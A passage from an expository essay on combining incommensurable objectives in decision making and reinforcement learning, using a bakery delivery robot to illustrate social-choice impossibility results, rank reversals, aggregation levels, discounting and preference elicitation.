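The baker's scales don't quite fit the theorem, because the net return has a meaningful zero and the score may not, but this makes little difference. *Social Welfare Orderings for Different Subgroup Utility Scales* covers combinations of ordinal, interval and ratio scales, and reports that one group of scales still determines the whole ranking if nothing links the groups. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, apply this result to concepts such as democracy, which depends on voter turnout, civil liberties and other factors. If the result held without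 qualification, only one of these factors could affect which country is more democratic. They find that incredible and look for the assumption at fault.

A designer could drop the requirement that the ranking be complete and transitive. Without completeness, the designer can rank one round above another only when it is better on both scales, which gives the Pareto front again. Without transitivity, a majority of criteria can decide each pair, but the resulting ranking may contain a cycle. A robot also needs only a winner, not a full ranking. Hedden and Nebel reply that similar impossibility theorems exist for methods that only pick winners, and they suspect that one holds for mixed scales too.

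The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to the universal domain. She argued that if a criterion seems to score an option differently, either the criterion or the option has changed, so we needn't ask how to rank the same options with different numbers. Hedden and Nebel answer that we may not know the numbers in advance. This is a good answer for the robot, because its designer has to write the rule before the first delivery. They add that a version of the theorem holds even for one fixed set of facts, if the options are varied enough and only their numbers affect the ranking.

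The fourth condition matters most because it specifies what a designer may change without changing the problem. The table lists the methods that remain under different versions of this condition. All of them also satisfy the other three conditions and *continuity*, which means tiny changes in the numbers can't overturn a clear preference.

| Changes that must not affect the ranking | Methods that remain |
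| --- | --- |
| Any change on either scale that keeps the order | One criterion decides |
| Separate changes of zero and unit | One criterion decides |
| Separate changes of unit, with negative values allowed | One criterion decides |
| Separate changes of unit, with positive values only | Weighted product |
| Separate changes of zero, but the same change of unit on both | Weighted sum |

The last row describes a baker who has stated an exchange rate between the two units, so adding is the only method left.

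### Multiplying instead of adding

The weighted product is the one compromise that needs no link between the units. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that it is the only continuous method available if both scales have true zeros and all values are positive. For the baker, it has the form

value = score^w × return^(1 − w)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. At equal weights, we can simply multiply the two numbers. This gives 180 for A, 330 for B, 140 for C and 200 for D, so B is best. Scoring out of 1,000 multiplies all four products by 100 and leaves the order alone. The agent that maximised Nash welfare while gathering gold, gems and swords kept roughly the same mix for this reason.

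The product sets an exchange rate between percentage changes in the score and in the return. At equal weights, a 1% loss in one cancels out a 1% gain in the other. This makes a point of score worth about 9 euros at B but 35 at C, because C's score is low and its return is high. The theorem doesn't determine w, so someone still has to choose it, but B ranks first for any w between about 0.18 and 0.71.

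The product also depends on where the zeros are. Suppose the bakery leases the robot for 100 euros a day, and the four net returns already include this cost. If the bookkeeper moves the lease to another account, every net return rises by 100 euros.

| Trajectory | Score | Product, original returns | Product, returns 100 higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 180 | **1,080** |
| B | 6 | **330** | 930 |
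| C | 2 | 140 | 340 |
| D | 5 | 200 | 700 |

A now wins, although the bakery pays the same lease whichever round the robot runs. Charging each round another 50 euros instead would make C win, with 40 against 30 for B. Neither change would alter the winner under a sum. Perhaps a richer baker should care less about each euro and more about courtesy, but then the zero should come from the baker's whole income, not from the way the bakery keeps its accounts.

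The score also needs a true zero. If a score of 0 means that the baker hates a round, the product of score and earnings is 0 whether the round earns 1 euro or 1,000. When earnings are negative, ranking by the product can even put a dominated round first. If two rounds each lose 80 euros, the one that scores 9 gets −720 and the one that scores 2 gets −160, so the round the baker likes less ranks higher.

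When values may be negative, any continuous method must let one criterion decide everything, as Weymark and Tsui proved. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof. Suppose the baker gives negative scores to rounds they dislike, and call a round neutral if it scores 0 and breaks even. Because the units are arbitrary, all rounds that the baker likes but that lose money must compare with the neutral round in the same way. If a round the baker likes slightly that loses a million euros ranks below the neutral round, so does a round they like greatly that loses one cent. Likewise, all rounds that the baker dislikes but that make money must compare with the neutral round in the same way.

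One of the two kinds must be better than the neutral round. If both were worse, a round that scores 0 and loses 1 euro would be worse too, by the Pareto condition. By continuity, a slight enough dislike with no loss would be less bad than losing that euro, and a small enough loss would be less bad than that dislike. But changing the unit of money can turn the 1-euro loss into the small loss, so both losses must compare with the dislike in the same way, which is a contradiction. Nebel shows that a single criterion decides every comparison with the neutral round, and then extends this to all other pairs.

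The product thus suits a robot whose rounds always make a profit and whose user gives scores on a ratio scale. Few users' scores are likely to be on such a scale, and delivery rounds sometimes lose money.

### A change of unit or a change in the world

The theorem's invariance condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose every net return doubles. If this is because the robot has started counting in half-euros, the choice shouldn't change. But if all the fees and costs have really doubled, the baker may want a different round.

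At 5 euros per point, B is the best of the original rounds. If the returns double, the totals become 85 for A, 140 for B, 150 for C and 105 for D, so C is best. If the robot is instead reporting the same returns in half-euros, the rate becomes 10 half-euros per point, the totals are 130, 170, 160 and 130, and B is still best. The scores and returns are the same numbers in both cases, so a method that uses only those numbers has to choose the same round in both.

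Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, make this objection for the well-being of two people. In their example, option x gives them 40 and 70, and option y gives them 50 each. A planner prefers x because its total is higher, but gives priority to the worse-off person whenever anyone falls below a threshold. If everyone's well-being then halves, to 20 and 35 under x and 25 each under y, the planner prefers y. If the unit of measurement is also halved, the numbers return to their original values. The planner should still prefer y, because nobody's life has improved, but independence requires a preference for x because the numbers are the same as before.

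Their solution is to include the scales in the problem along with the numbers. Each pair of scales then has its own ranking rule, and a change of unit converts one rule into another. This allows both a rate of 5 euros per point on a scale out of 10 and a minimum return of 50 euros. Hedden and Nebel also think that the theorem relies on an overly restrictive view of measurement.

This seems right, and it means the theorem rules out a compromise based on unlabelled numbers alone, but not one based on a rate that the baker has stated in named units. Hedden and Nebel are wary of assuming that different dimensions are comparable, because it seems nonsensical to compare how much a person knows with how much pleasure they feel. A rate doesn't require the baker to make that kind of comparison, since it only records which of two rounds the baker would choose. But including the scales doesn't determine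 the rate, so a designer who has no answer from the baker is no better off.

### When rewards have only an order

Designers sometimes know only that one reward is better than another. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) shows that the best policy can then depend on the numbers they make up. In its example, an agent can repeat a safe action for a small reward, or take a risky action for a large reward, but half the time it must then spend a step earning nothing. A reward counts half as much for each step it is delayed. If the large, small and zero rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the risky policy is worth 3.2 and the safe one 2. If they are 10, 9 and 0, which keeps the same order, the risky policy is worth 16 and the safe one 18. With only two levels of reward, any two numbers in the right order give the same best policy.

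Weng instead counts how often a policy earns each level of reward and compares these counts with a *reference point*, such as the counts for a policy already in use. A policy's value is the probability that a reward drawn at random from it is at least as good as one drawn from the reference. Suppose a robot can take route X, where 48% of the steps are bad and 52% are good, or route Y, where 38% are bad and 62% are fair.

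| Reference point (bad, fair, good) | Value of X | Value of Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One third each | **0.68** | 0.54 |
| 20%, 70%, 10% | 0.62 | **0.63** |

The reference point turns the levels into numbers. If bad, fair and good each make up one third of it, they are worth 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which gives the same ranking as numbering them 1, 2 and 3. So a designer who numbers the levels in equal steps has implicitly chosen this reference point. Weng concedes in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* that the approach moves the difficulty from choosing numbers to choosing a reference point. Choosing a reference point may still be easier. For a robot that crosses dangerous ground, an operator may not know how many mildly dangerous steps are as bad as one very dangerous step, but can point to a path with acceptable risks.

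Comparing policies directly would avoid the reference point, but it can produce cycles. Suppose there are five levels, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Policy P earns level 2 in 51% of steps and level 5 in the rest, Q always earns level 3, and R earns level 1 in 49% of steps and level 4 in the rest. If one step is drawn at random from each policy, P beats Q 51% of the time and Q beats R 51% of the time, but R beats P 74% of the time.

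Weng's second method compares policies by a *quantile* of the reward, such as the median. The designer must choose the quantile but doesn't need numerical rewards or a reference point. A cautious designer could choose the 5% quantile and maximise the reward level that the agent reaches in at least 95% of steps. Weng proved that, for any given starting state, some policy without randomness or memory is optimal.

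But the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. The median step is good on route X and fair on route Y, so a robot at the fork should take X. Now suppose the robot starts further back, with an even chance of reaching the fork or another road where 60% of the steps are bad and 40% are fair. Planning to take X then makes 54% of all steps bad, so the median is bad. Planning to take Y makes 49% bad, so the median is fair. The robot should therefore plan to take Y, even though switching to X would be better if it reached the fork.

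Each method works on one scale. To include the baker's euros, a designer could calculate how often a round beats a reference on score and how often it beats it on return. The rankings by score and by return don't establish that these two frequencies should count equally.

### How a bad round can change the choice

Normalisation and PROMETHEE violate independence, so it matters how easily another option can change their results. Suppose the robot finds a round E that scores 2 and loses 80 euros. Every other round dominates it, so nobody would run it.

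Including E triples the range of net returns, from 50 euros to 150, while the scores still run from 2 to 9. Under range normalisation, the value of a point rises from 7.14 to 21.43 euros, well above the 11.67 at which A overtakes B. A's average becomes 0.83 and B's 0.74. With z-scores, a point is now worth about 20 euros, and A ranks above B by 0.79 to 0.55. A also ranks above B by Chebyshev distance, at 0.17 to B's 0.21.

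PROMETHEE, which compares the rounds in pairs, keeps B first because E loses to both A and B on both scales. With the simplest preference function and equal weights, B's net flow is 0.50 and A's is 0.25. But other dominated rounds can change which round ranks first. If E is replaced by F, which scores 8 and earns 10 euros, and G, which scores 7 and earns 15 euros, A beats both new rounds on both scales, while B beats them only on return. A's net flow then rises to 0.40 and B's falls to 0.20.

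| Method, with equal weights | A to D | With E | With F and G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range normalisation | B | **A** | B |
| z-scores | B | **A** | B |
| Chebyshev distance | B | **A** | B |
| TOPSIS | B | B | B |
| PROMETHEE | B | B | **A** |

TOPSIS passes both tests, but changing another option can still change its choice. If E lost 200 euros instead of 80, TOPSIS would choose A, which would score 0.84 against 0.82 for B.

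Decision analysts call such a change in the order of two options a *rank reversal*. Deleting dominated rounds before calculating anything removes E, F and G, but it doesn't remove a round that scores 9.1 and loses 80 euros, because no other round dominates it. When the robot finds that round, range normalisation again switches from B to A. Deleting dominated rounds also removes D. B was ahead under PROMETHEE only because it beat D, so without D the net flows of A, B and C are all zero.

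The other methods avoid rank reversals by giving up something else.

| Method | What it gives up or requires |
| --- | --- |
| Adding raw numbers | Gives up invariance to changes of unit |
| Adding at a stated rate | Requires the user to link the two units |
| Multiplying | Requires true zeros and positive values |
| Strict lexicographic order | Lets the second scale count only in ties |
| Minimum on one scale | Requires a limit in named units |
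| ELECTRE | May leave pairs undecided or fail to give a transitive order |
| Pareto front | Leaves all undominated options unranked |

Slack in a lexicographic order doesn't belong in this table, because a new round with a high score can change the choice.

### Whether preferences may depend on the options present

Someone who favours normalisation can reply that rank reversals are not a defect, because preferences may depend on which options are present. A gap of 35 euros looks large if every round earns between 20 and 70 euros, but small if a round could lose 80. If nobody has said what counts as a large difference, the spread of the options may be the best evidence, and a new option adds to it. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that a voting procedure can construct comparisons between people in this way if we drop independence, but they doubt that the resulting ranking would be adequate for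 judging what is better for society.

A new option can carry information about the existing ones. If E shows that the robot gets stuck in narrow streets, and A uses the same streets, then A's expected return should fall. Independence allows the ranking of A and B to change in that case, because A's own numbers have changed. It rules out a change only when the numbers for both stay the same. The 35-euro difference between them then buys as much flour as before, and it is hard to see why a loss that the bakery will never make should raise what the baker would pay for courtesy.

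The evidence from the spread is also easy to distort, because a robot could run any number of terrible rounds and someone has to decide which to list. If E lost 10,000 euros, range normalisation would value a point at about 1,439 euros. A supplier who wanted the robot to run A could get this result by adding a useless round to the menu.

Some bakers may come to prefer A once they have heard about E. The robot should respect that change, but it has to learn of it from the baker. A formula that switches to A whenever E appears would also switch for a baker who still prefers B.

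The usual remedy is to fix the reference points in advance. If the designer sets the ranges at 2 to 9 points and 20 to 70 euros and never changes them, E averages −1, B stays at 0.64, and no new round can reverse the order of two others. But these ranges imply an exchange rate of 7.14 euros per point. Another designer might use the full scoring scale, from 0 to 10, and returns from −100 to 100 euros to allow for bad days, which would raise the rate to 20 euros per point and select A. Neither pair of ranges is more objective, so the designer should show the baker the implied rate before adopting it.

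A similar remedy for PROMETHEE is to compare every round with a fixed list of reference rounds. If the list contains A to D, B stays first when F and G appear. If F and G are on the list from the start, A comes first. The list contains no rate in euros per point, but whoever draws it up still decides whether the baker's three points outweigh the 35 euros.

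## Aggregating by step, by trajectory or by policy

Even if the baker and the designer agree on a rule for combining the score with the net return, they still have to decide when the robot should apply it. The robot could combine the two numbers after every delivery and add up the results, combine the totals at the end of the round, or combine the averages over many rounds. With some rules, the ranking depends on this choice, so two people can agree on the rule and still want different robots.

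*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) defines the three options. Let u be the rule, Rₜ the list of values gained at step t (here points and euros), γ the discount factor for later steps, and E the average over all possible outcomes.

| Level | What the agent maximises |
| --- | --- |
| Step | E[Σₜ γᵗ u(Rₜ)] |
| Trajectory | E[u(Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ)] |
| Policy | u(E[Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ]) |

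### Why a weighted sum gives one answer

A weighted sum ranks policies the same way at all three levels. If pₜ is the points and mₜ the euros gained at step t, and a point is worth r euros, then

Σₜ γᵗ(r pₜ + mₜ) = r Σₜ γᵗpₜ + Σₜ γᵗmₜ

and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Suppose the first half of round B brings 2 points and 30 euros and the second half brings 4 points and 25 euros. At 5 euros per point, the halves are worth 40 and 45, which add up to the 85 that B is worth as a whole. This works only if r stays fixed and both scales have the same discount factor.

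It also requires the baker's scores for the parts to add up to the score for the whole, which may not be how people score. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), a robot in a grid has to reach a treasure quickly, and every step costs 1. One clip shows two steps towards the treasure, and another shows one step away from it. The first clip has the higher cost, but most people would prefer it because of what they expect to happen next. If the baker scores each half of a round this way, the score for the first half already includes what the baker expects from the second, so adding the two scores counts the second half twice.

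Planning algorithms depend on additivity through *Bellman's principle*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows:

V(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

An agent can therefore work backwards from the end and store one number per state. The reward already earned adds the same amount to every way of continuing, so it can't change which one is best. For example, a robot that makes 20 choices between two actions has about a million possible trajectories, but if it can be in only 50 states at each step, it has to compare only 2,000 combinations of step, state and action.

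### How a shared beginning can reverse a ranking

Now suppose the designer rescales both quantities and ranks rounds by the smaller of the two totals, so that the robot neglects neither. The robot can end its round by gaining either (2, 2) or (4, 1). Taken alone, the first ending is better, because its smaller value is 2 and the second's is 1. But if the robot has already gained (0, 5), the totals are (2, 7) and (4, 6). Their smaller values are 2 and 4, so the second ending is better.

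Applying the same rule at each step and adding the results gives 0 + 2 for the first ending and 0 + 1 for the second, so the order doesn't reverse. What the robot should do after the same first half therefore depends on the level at which the rule is applied.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022) state in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* that Bellman's equation no longer holds with a non-linear rule, because the best value of past and future together is not the value of the past plus the best value of the future. Standard shortest-path methods can fail with a weighted maximum for the same reason.

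The right level depends on whether a later gain can make up for an earlier shortfall. If a courteous second half makes up for a rude first half, the robot should combine totals. Mertens and colleagues give an example where it should not. The risk of injury in a car crash rises faster than the force of impact, and many light bumps don't add up to one severe crash, so the rule should apply to each impact separately.

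A reward for each step can still represent a rule about totals if it may depend on everything that happened before. Bowling and colleagues point out that the four axioms of expected utility are enough for this. The reward for a step is the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. In the example, finishing with (4, 1) earns a reward of 1 if the first half brought nothing and 4 if it brought (0, 5), so the agent needs to remember the first half.

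### Adding the totals to the state

The agent only has to remember the running totals, not its whole history. If the designer makes them part of the state, "at the corner with (0, 0)" and "at the corner with (0, 5)" become different states, each with its own best action, and Bellman's principle holds again. The oversubscription planner likewise includes its remaining budget in the state.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example in which remembering past rewards doubles an agent's average utility. The agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, then chooses one of the two. Its utility is the smaller of its two reward totals. If it remembers the first reward, it picks the other and always ends with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. Without that memory, it picks the same reward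 again half the time and gets a utility of 0, so it averages 2.

Tracking running totals enlarges the state space. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) tracks one remaining budget and rounds it to one of 2H/ε values, where H is the number of steps and ε the precision. With 100 steps and a precision of 0.1, each state needs 2,000 copies. Tracking two totals this finely could take four million copies. The extra memory is unnecessary if the robot always reaches a given state with the same totals, as it does when it follows a fixed plan and nothing happens by chance.

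Vamplew and Foale also warn that an agent that acts on its running totals needs rewards for as long as it works, while an ordinary agent stops needing them once it has finished learning. Researchers often train robots with thermal cameras or motion sensors that measure the reward, then deploy them without this equipment. The baker's robot can count its own fees, but to keep a running total of the baker's scores, it needs either the baker to keep scoring or a model that predicts the scores.

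A model that predicts average rewards isn't always good enough. In the example above, it would predict (2, 2) after the first step regardless of what the agent had actually received, and the agent would again average 2. The agent should then have chosen a guaranteed (3, 3) at the start if that option was available. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent with the predicted rewards from the beginning if the real ones won't be available later.

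### One round or many

Aggregating by trajectory and by policy can give different results when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a policy is equally likely to produce (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the rule is again to take the smaller value. Aggregating by policy applies the rule to the average outcome, (5, 5), and gives 5. Aggregating by trajectory applies it to each outcome before averaging, which gives 0 because both outcomes score 0.

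Someone who will live through only one trajectory should average the worths of the possible trajectories, because they will never experience the average outcome. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a patient choosing a treatment. They also describe a commuter who can judge a route by its average, because the employer doesn't mind an occasional late arrival and early days make up for late ones. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter has to judge each journey separately.

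The choice of level can change which of the baker's options wins. Suppose the robot ranks rounds by score times net return, and each morning it can either run D or toss a coin between A and C. Tossing the coin averages 5.5 points and 45 euros, which is better than D on both scales, and the product of these averages is 247.5 against D's 200. But the products for A and C are 180 and 140, which average only 160. A baker who looks at the month's totals should prefer the coin, while one who wants every morning to be tolerable may prefer D.

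Scoring the average is an approximation even for a user with many rounds ahead. If the robot faces the lottery over (10, 0) and (0, 10) on 30 mornings, one scale will usually get more than the other by chance, and the smaller of the two daily averages has an expected value of about 4.3. Over 300 mornings, this rises to about 4.8. A robot that could choose the outcomes would do better by alternating between them, which gives exactly 5 on each scale over any even number of mornings, but it would have to remember what it did the day before.

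### When several levels matter at once

Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can call for more than one level of aggregation. They schedule three workers and three toxic tasks over 30 days. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus noise. Harm rises steeply at around 25 units in a day and 400 in a month.

The most skilled worker receives about 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, and the other two would receive 28 and 56. Only the most skilled worker can do this task within the daily limit, but doing it every day would give them about 525 units a month, so no schedule keeps everyone below both the daily and monthly limits.

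When the agent minimised harm step by step, it learned to keep each worker on the task that matched their skill. When it minimised harm by trajectory, it rotated the workers to keep everyone's monthly dose near 400, which sometimes meant exceeding the daily limit. When it scored average monthly doses, it protected the two more skilled workers at the expense of the third. A combined objective, which multiplied all three measures, put the least skilled worker on the most toxic task even more often.

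The last two results arise partly because the harm curve flattens at high doses, so badly overexposing one worker can count as less harm than slightly overexposing three. The comparison is also rough, because each objective had its own learning algorithm and only three runs. But the conflict between the daily and monthly limits doesn't depend on the algorithm, and an employer who checked only one limit would miss it.

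### Two discount rates

A fixed exchange rate doesn't guarantee consistent plans if the two scales have different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with a person who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. The value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by a tenth. The person adds the two discounted totals.

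| Plan | Value today |
| --- | --- |
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | **3.20** |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day, the person faces the same four values and again prefers to start a day later. They end up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

The baker's robot can have the same problem. Suppose a point is worth 5 euros, and the baker discounts liking by a half each day and money by a tenth. Today B beats C by 85 to 80. For tomorrow's round, valued today, the points are worth half as much and the euros nine tenths as much, so C beats B by 68 to 64.5. The robot therefore plans to run B today and C from tomorrow on, which is worth 725 in total. But tomorrow B will again beat C for that day, so if the robot replans each day, it will always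 run B. That is worth 610, less than the 720 from running C every day.

Pitis proves that no clever choice of fixed weights can avoid this. The theorem rests on four requirements:

- The preferences for each objective, and the combined preferences, satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- Today's preferences about tomorrow's actions are the same as tomorrow's preferences about them. Pitis calls this *dynamic consistency*.
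- If every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combination.
- The method works for any set of objectives, including ones with different discount factors, and every objective has some influence.

No method meets all four if each state has to be judged without regard to its history. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the first and third requirements make the combined value a weighted sum with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Consider taking an action and then following a policy Π. Discounting each objective separately and then adding gives

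w₁[R₁ + γ₁V₁(Π)] + w₂[R₂ + γ₂V₂(Π)]

Dynamic consistency requires the combined value to have a reward R and discount factor γ of its own, so it must also equal

R + γ[w₁V₁(Π) + w₂V₂(Π)]

Since V₁ and V₂ can vary separately as Π changes, the two expressions match only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ. If the objectives have different discount factors, at least one of the requirements therefore fails.

The agent can avoid this problem by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, which takes only one extra number per objective. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work is now worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing for one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person starts work.

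This makes the plan consistent by letting the first day's preferences control all later ones. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work is about 0.3% of its initial value. Pitis doubts that anyone should be bound this way, since preferences change, and suggests *historical discounting*, in which the weights drift back towards the person's current preferences.

In one test, the person gradually comes to value an occasional day off. An agent that ignores the past plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635 by the person's first-day preferences. An agent fully bound by those preferences plays once and then works forever, for 3.200. With a drift of 5% per step, the agent plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day, for 3.163. This takes the later preferences into account with very little loss by the first-day preferences. A theorem can't settle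 whether even that loss is acceptable, and Pitis also leaves open how to choose the discount factor for the combination.

### Plans that change when the agent recalculates

Limits on averages can cause the same kind of inconsistency without any discounting. Suppose roadworks leave the robot only round D on half of all mornings, and the baker wants an average of 50 euros. Since D earns 40, the robot has to average 60 on the other mornings, which again means running C on a third of them and B on the rest. But a robot that recalculates on an open morning finds that B earns 55 euros, which is enough, and that the baker prefers it to C. If it does this every time, it never runs C, and the average falls to 47.5.

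*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example that Haviv published in 1996. The agent has an even chance of entering a region that pays nothing, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it chooses between a safe region that pays $10 a step and a riskier one that pays $20 a step, where it spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

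If the agent plans from the start, it has to choose the safe region, because the riskier one would bring the expected share to 15%, which is over the limit. Once it reaches the choice, though, the riskier region's 10% is within the limit. Chong and colleagues show that the original plan stays optimal if the agent carries an adjusted limit with it. Here the adjusted limit at the point of choice is 5%, because half of 20% has already used up most of the original limit.

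They admit that this seems odd, since the agent gives up $10 a step because of a region it can no longer enter. The adjustment can also go the other way. In another of their examples, a person must keep the expected risk of going broke below 30% and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. The best plan lets a winner squander everything, because a win is so unlikely that it barely affects the average risk.

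Applying the limit to each trajectory separately would stop the lottery winner, but in Haviv's example no policy could then meet it. Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to what a decision can affect, which allows the $20 region. That suits a process that enters one region and stays there, but not the baker if the 50 euros have to cover a month's loan payments, because the other mornings have to make up for the ones with roadworks.

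A limit on an average also conflicts with the independence axiom, as Bowling and colleagues show with their own example. For the baker, B is better than A because only B meets a minimum of 50 euros. If each is mixed with a three-quarters chance of C, the mixture with A averages 57.5 euros and 3.75 points, and the mixture with B averages 66.25 euros and 3 points. Both mixtures meet the minimum, so the better one is now the mixture with A, which averages more points. No single reward can represent preferences that reverse like this. A budget that the agent spends along one trajectory is easier to handle. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), several recent methods include the remaining budget in the state.

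### Preferences that no step-by-step reward can express

Some preferences about whole trajectories can't be expressed as a sum of step rewards that ignore earlier steps. Suppose the robot delivers to a building with two flats, and someone has to let it in. The baker wants it to ring exactly one bell, because ringing neither leaves it outside and ringing both annoys everyone. Ringing the second bell must then earn more than not ringing it if the robot hasn't rung the first, and less if it has, so the reward has to depend on what the robot did earlier.

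Recording in the state whether the robot has rung a bell solves this. *RLAF* (2025) generalises the idea to tasks whose subtasks must happen in order. A small automaton tracks how many subtasks the agent has completed, and the method ranks trajectories by that number and by the distance to the next subgoal. This works if the designer knows which parts of the past matter.

*A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) does not assume this. It starts with only a person's comparisons of whole trajectories, some of which may be incomparable, and gives each trajectory a list of numbers such that one trajectory is at least as good as another exactly when none of its numbers is lower. Finding the shortest such lists is NP-hard. The paper's faster method may use as many numbers per trajectory as there are trajectories in the largest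 set where no two are comparable. If the baker ranks B above D and finds every other pair incomparable, the faster method may use three numbers, although two, the score and the net return, would be enough.

These numbers apply to whole trajectories, so planning with them is still intractable in general. The method finally looks for per-step rewards whose totals approximate them. This makes planning fast again but loses some of what the person said. Drago and colleagues bound how far the resulting Pareto front can be from the true one.

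Preferences can also form a cycle. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who judges a robot's behaviour on position, speed and stability and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. Suppose behaviour X ranks first, second and third on these features respectively, Y ranks third, first and second, and Z ranks second, third and first. Then Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z, so the preferences are not transitive and no reward can represent them.

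The agent can still behave sensibly. Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy beats it on average when we compare everything the two policies do over the long run. If the robot can choose freely among X, Y and Z and all three margins are equal, it should choose each a third of the time.

They prove that such a policy always exists and needs no memory, provided that every fixed policy settles into a single long-run pattern. They also show that a linear program can find one, and that the program's size grows with the number of states times the number of actions. This makes the problem about as tractable as ordinary planning with a single reward, which they find surprising.

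The result is possible because the user compares one state and action with another, and the method averages these comparisons over time. Given the current state, earlier steps then don't affect the best choice, as with a weighted sum. The baker's wish about the two bells depends on whether the robot has already rung one, so it fits this method only if the state records that. An agent can therefore plan step by step without one combined reward, but it needs a memory when the value of a step depends on earlier steps.

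## What people's scores and weights measure

A robot with a good planner can still run the wrong round if its designer misunderstands what the baker's numbers mean. Most ways of combining the two scales assume that equal gaps in the score stand for equal differences in preference, so that going from 2 to 4 matters as much as going from 7 to 9. They also assume that a weight such as "60% for courtesy" expresses an exchange rate. These assumptions make it possible to calculate a total, but anyone who doubts them has a reason to use only the order of the scores, or to ask the baker about trades in euros.

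### Equal gaps on a scale

Surveys of well-being show how the first assumption can fail. They ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and researchers average the answers as if every point were worth the same. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, using a sample of 300 people that matched the UK population by age, sex and party. Participants rated descriptions of five lives, and the median ratings were evenly spaced at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. They also chose between one of these lives for certain and a gamble that could lead to a better or worse one.

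If two points were worth the same everywhere on the scale, an even chance of gaining or losing two points would be as good as no change. In gambles without a risk of death, 79% of participants were more cautious than that. For the median participant, a step down counted about 2.2 times as much as a step up. This figure is rough because the survey offered no risks of the worse life between one in two and one in five, so someone who refused the first and accepted the second could have any ratio from 1 to 4. People may also exaggerate small risks, and when Cooper and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect shrank but didn't disappear.

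They point out that a person can space their ratings evenly and still value the steps differently. An 8 may feel as far above a 6 as the 6 does above a 4, even though the person would give up more to avoid dropping from 6 to 4 than to rise from 6 to 8. The robot needs a measure of what the baker would give up, which evenly spaced scores don't provide. Answers to questions about gambles are only indirect evidence of it, because a general dislike of risk would produce the same answers.

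Asking people to value answers in money avoids the problem of what a point on a rating scale means. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that an answer rated 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully a fifth as good as one rated 5. They also object to using only comparisons, which is how most developers train language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often reduce even graded judgments such as "much better" to a plain win. Correcting dangerous medical advice then counts as much as correcting a spelling mistake. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can reliably find the model a person likes best from such comparisons alone.

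Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, for over 25,000 pairs of answers. This took roughly 6 to 10% longer than asking which answer was better. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on those simpler judgements. The test favours the first model because it measures how well each predicts amounts, but the result does suggest that the amounts were more than noise. The payments were hypothetical. To compare labellers, Whitfill and Slocum recommend dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which is again a form of normalisation.

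With a single baker, that last step is unnecessary. If the baker puts a price on having A instead of B, the designer doesn't need to know whether the three-point gap between them is equivalent to any other three-point gap.

### Sliders, choices and ratings

Asking users how strongly they prefer an option is more work for them than asking which one they prefer, so it is justified only if it improves a robot's behavior. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people compare two robot trajectories with a slider, where the middle means no preference and each end means a strong preference for one trajectory. They assume that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in value between the trajectories until the slider reaches an end.

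If that is right, two answers can determine the baker's exchange rate. Suppose the baker moves the slider 0.8 of the way towards B when comparing B with A, and 0.2 of the way when comparing B with C. If the exchange rate is r euros per point, B is better than A by 35 − 3r euros and better than C by 4r − 15 euros. Since 0.8 is four times 0.2, the first difference must be four times the second, so r is 5. Simply choosing B over both A and C would only have narrowed r to between 3.75 and 11.67.

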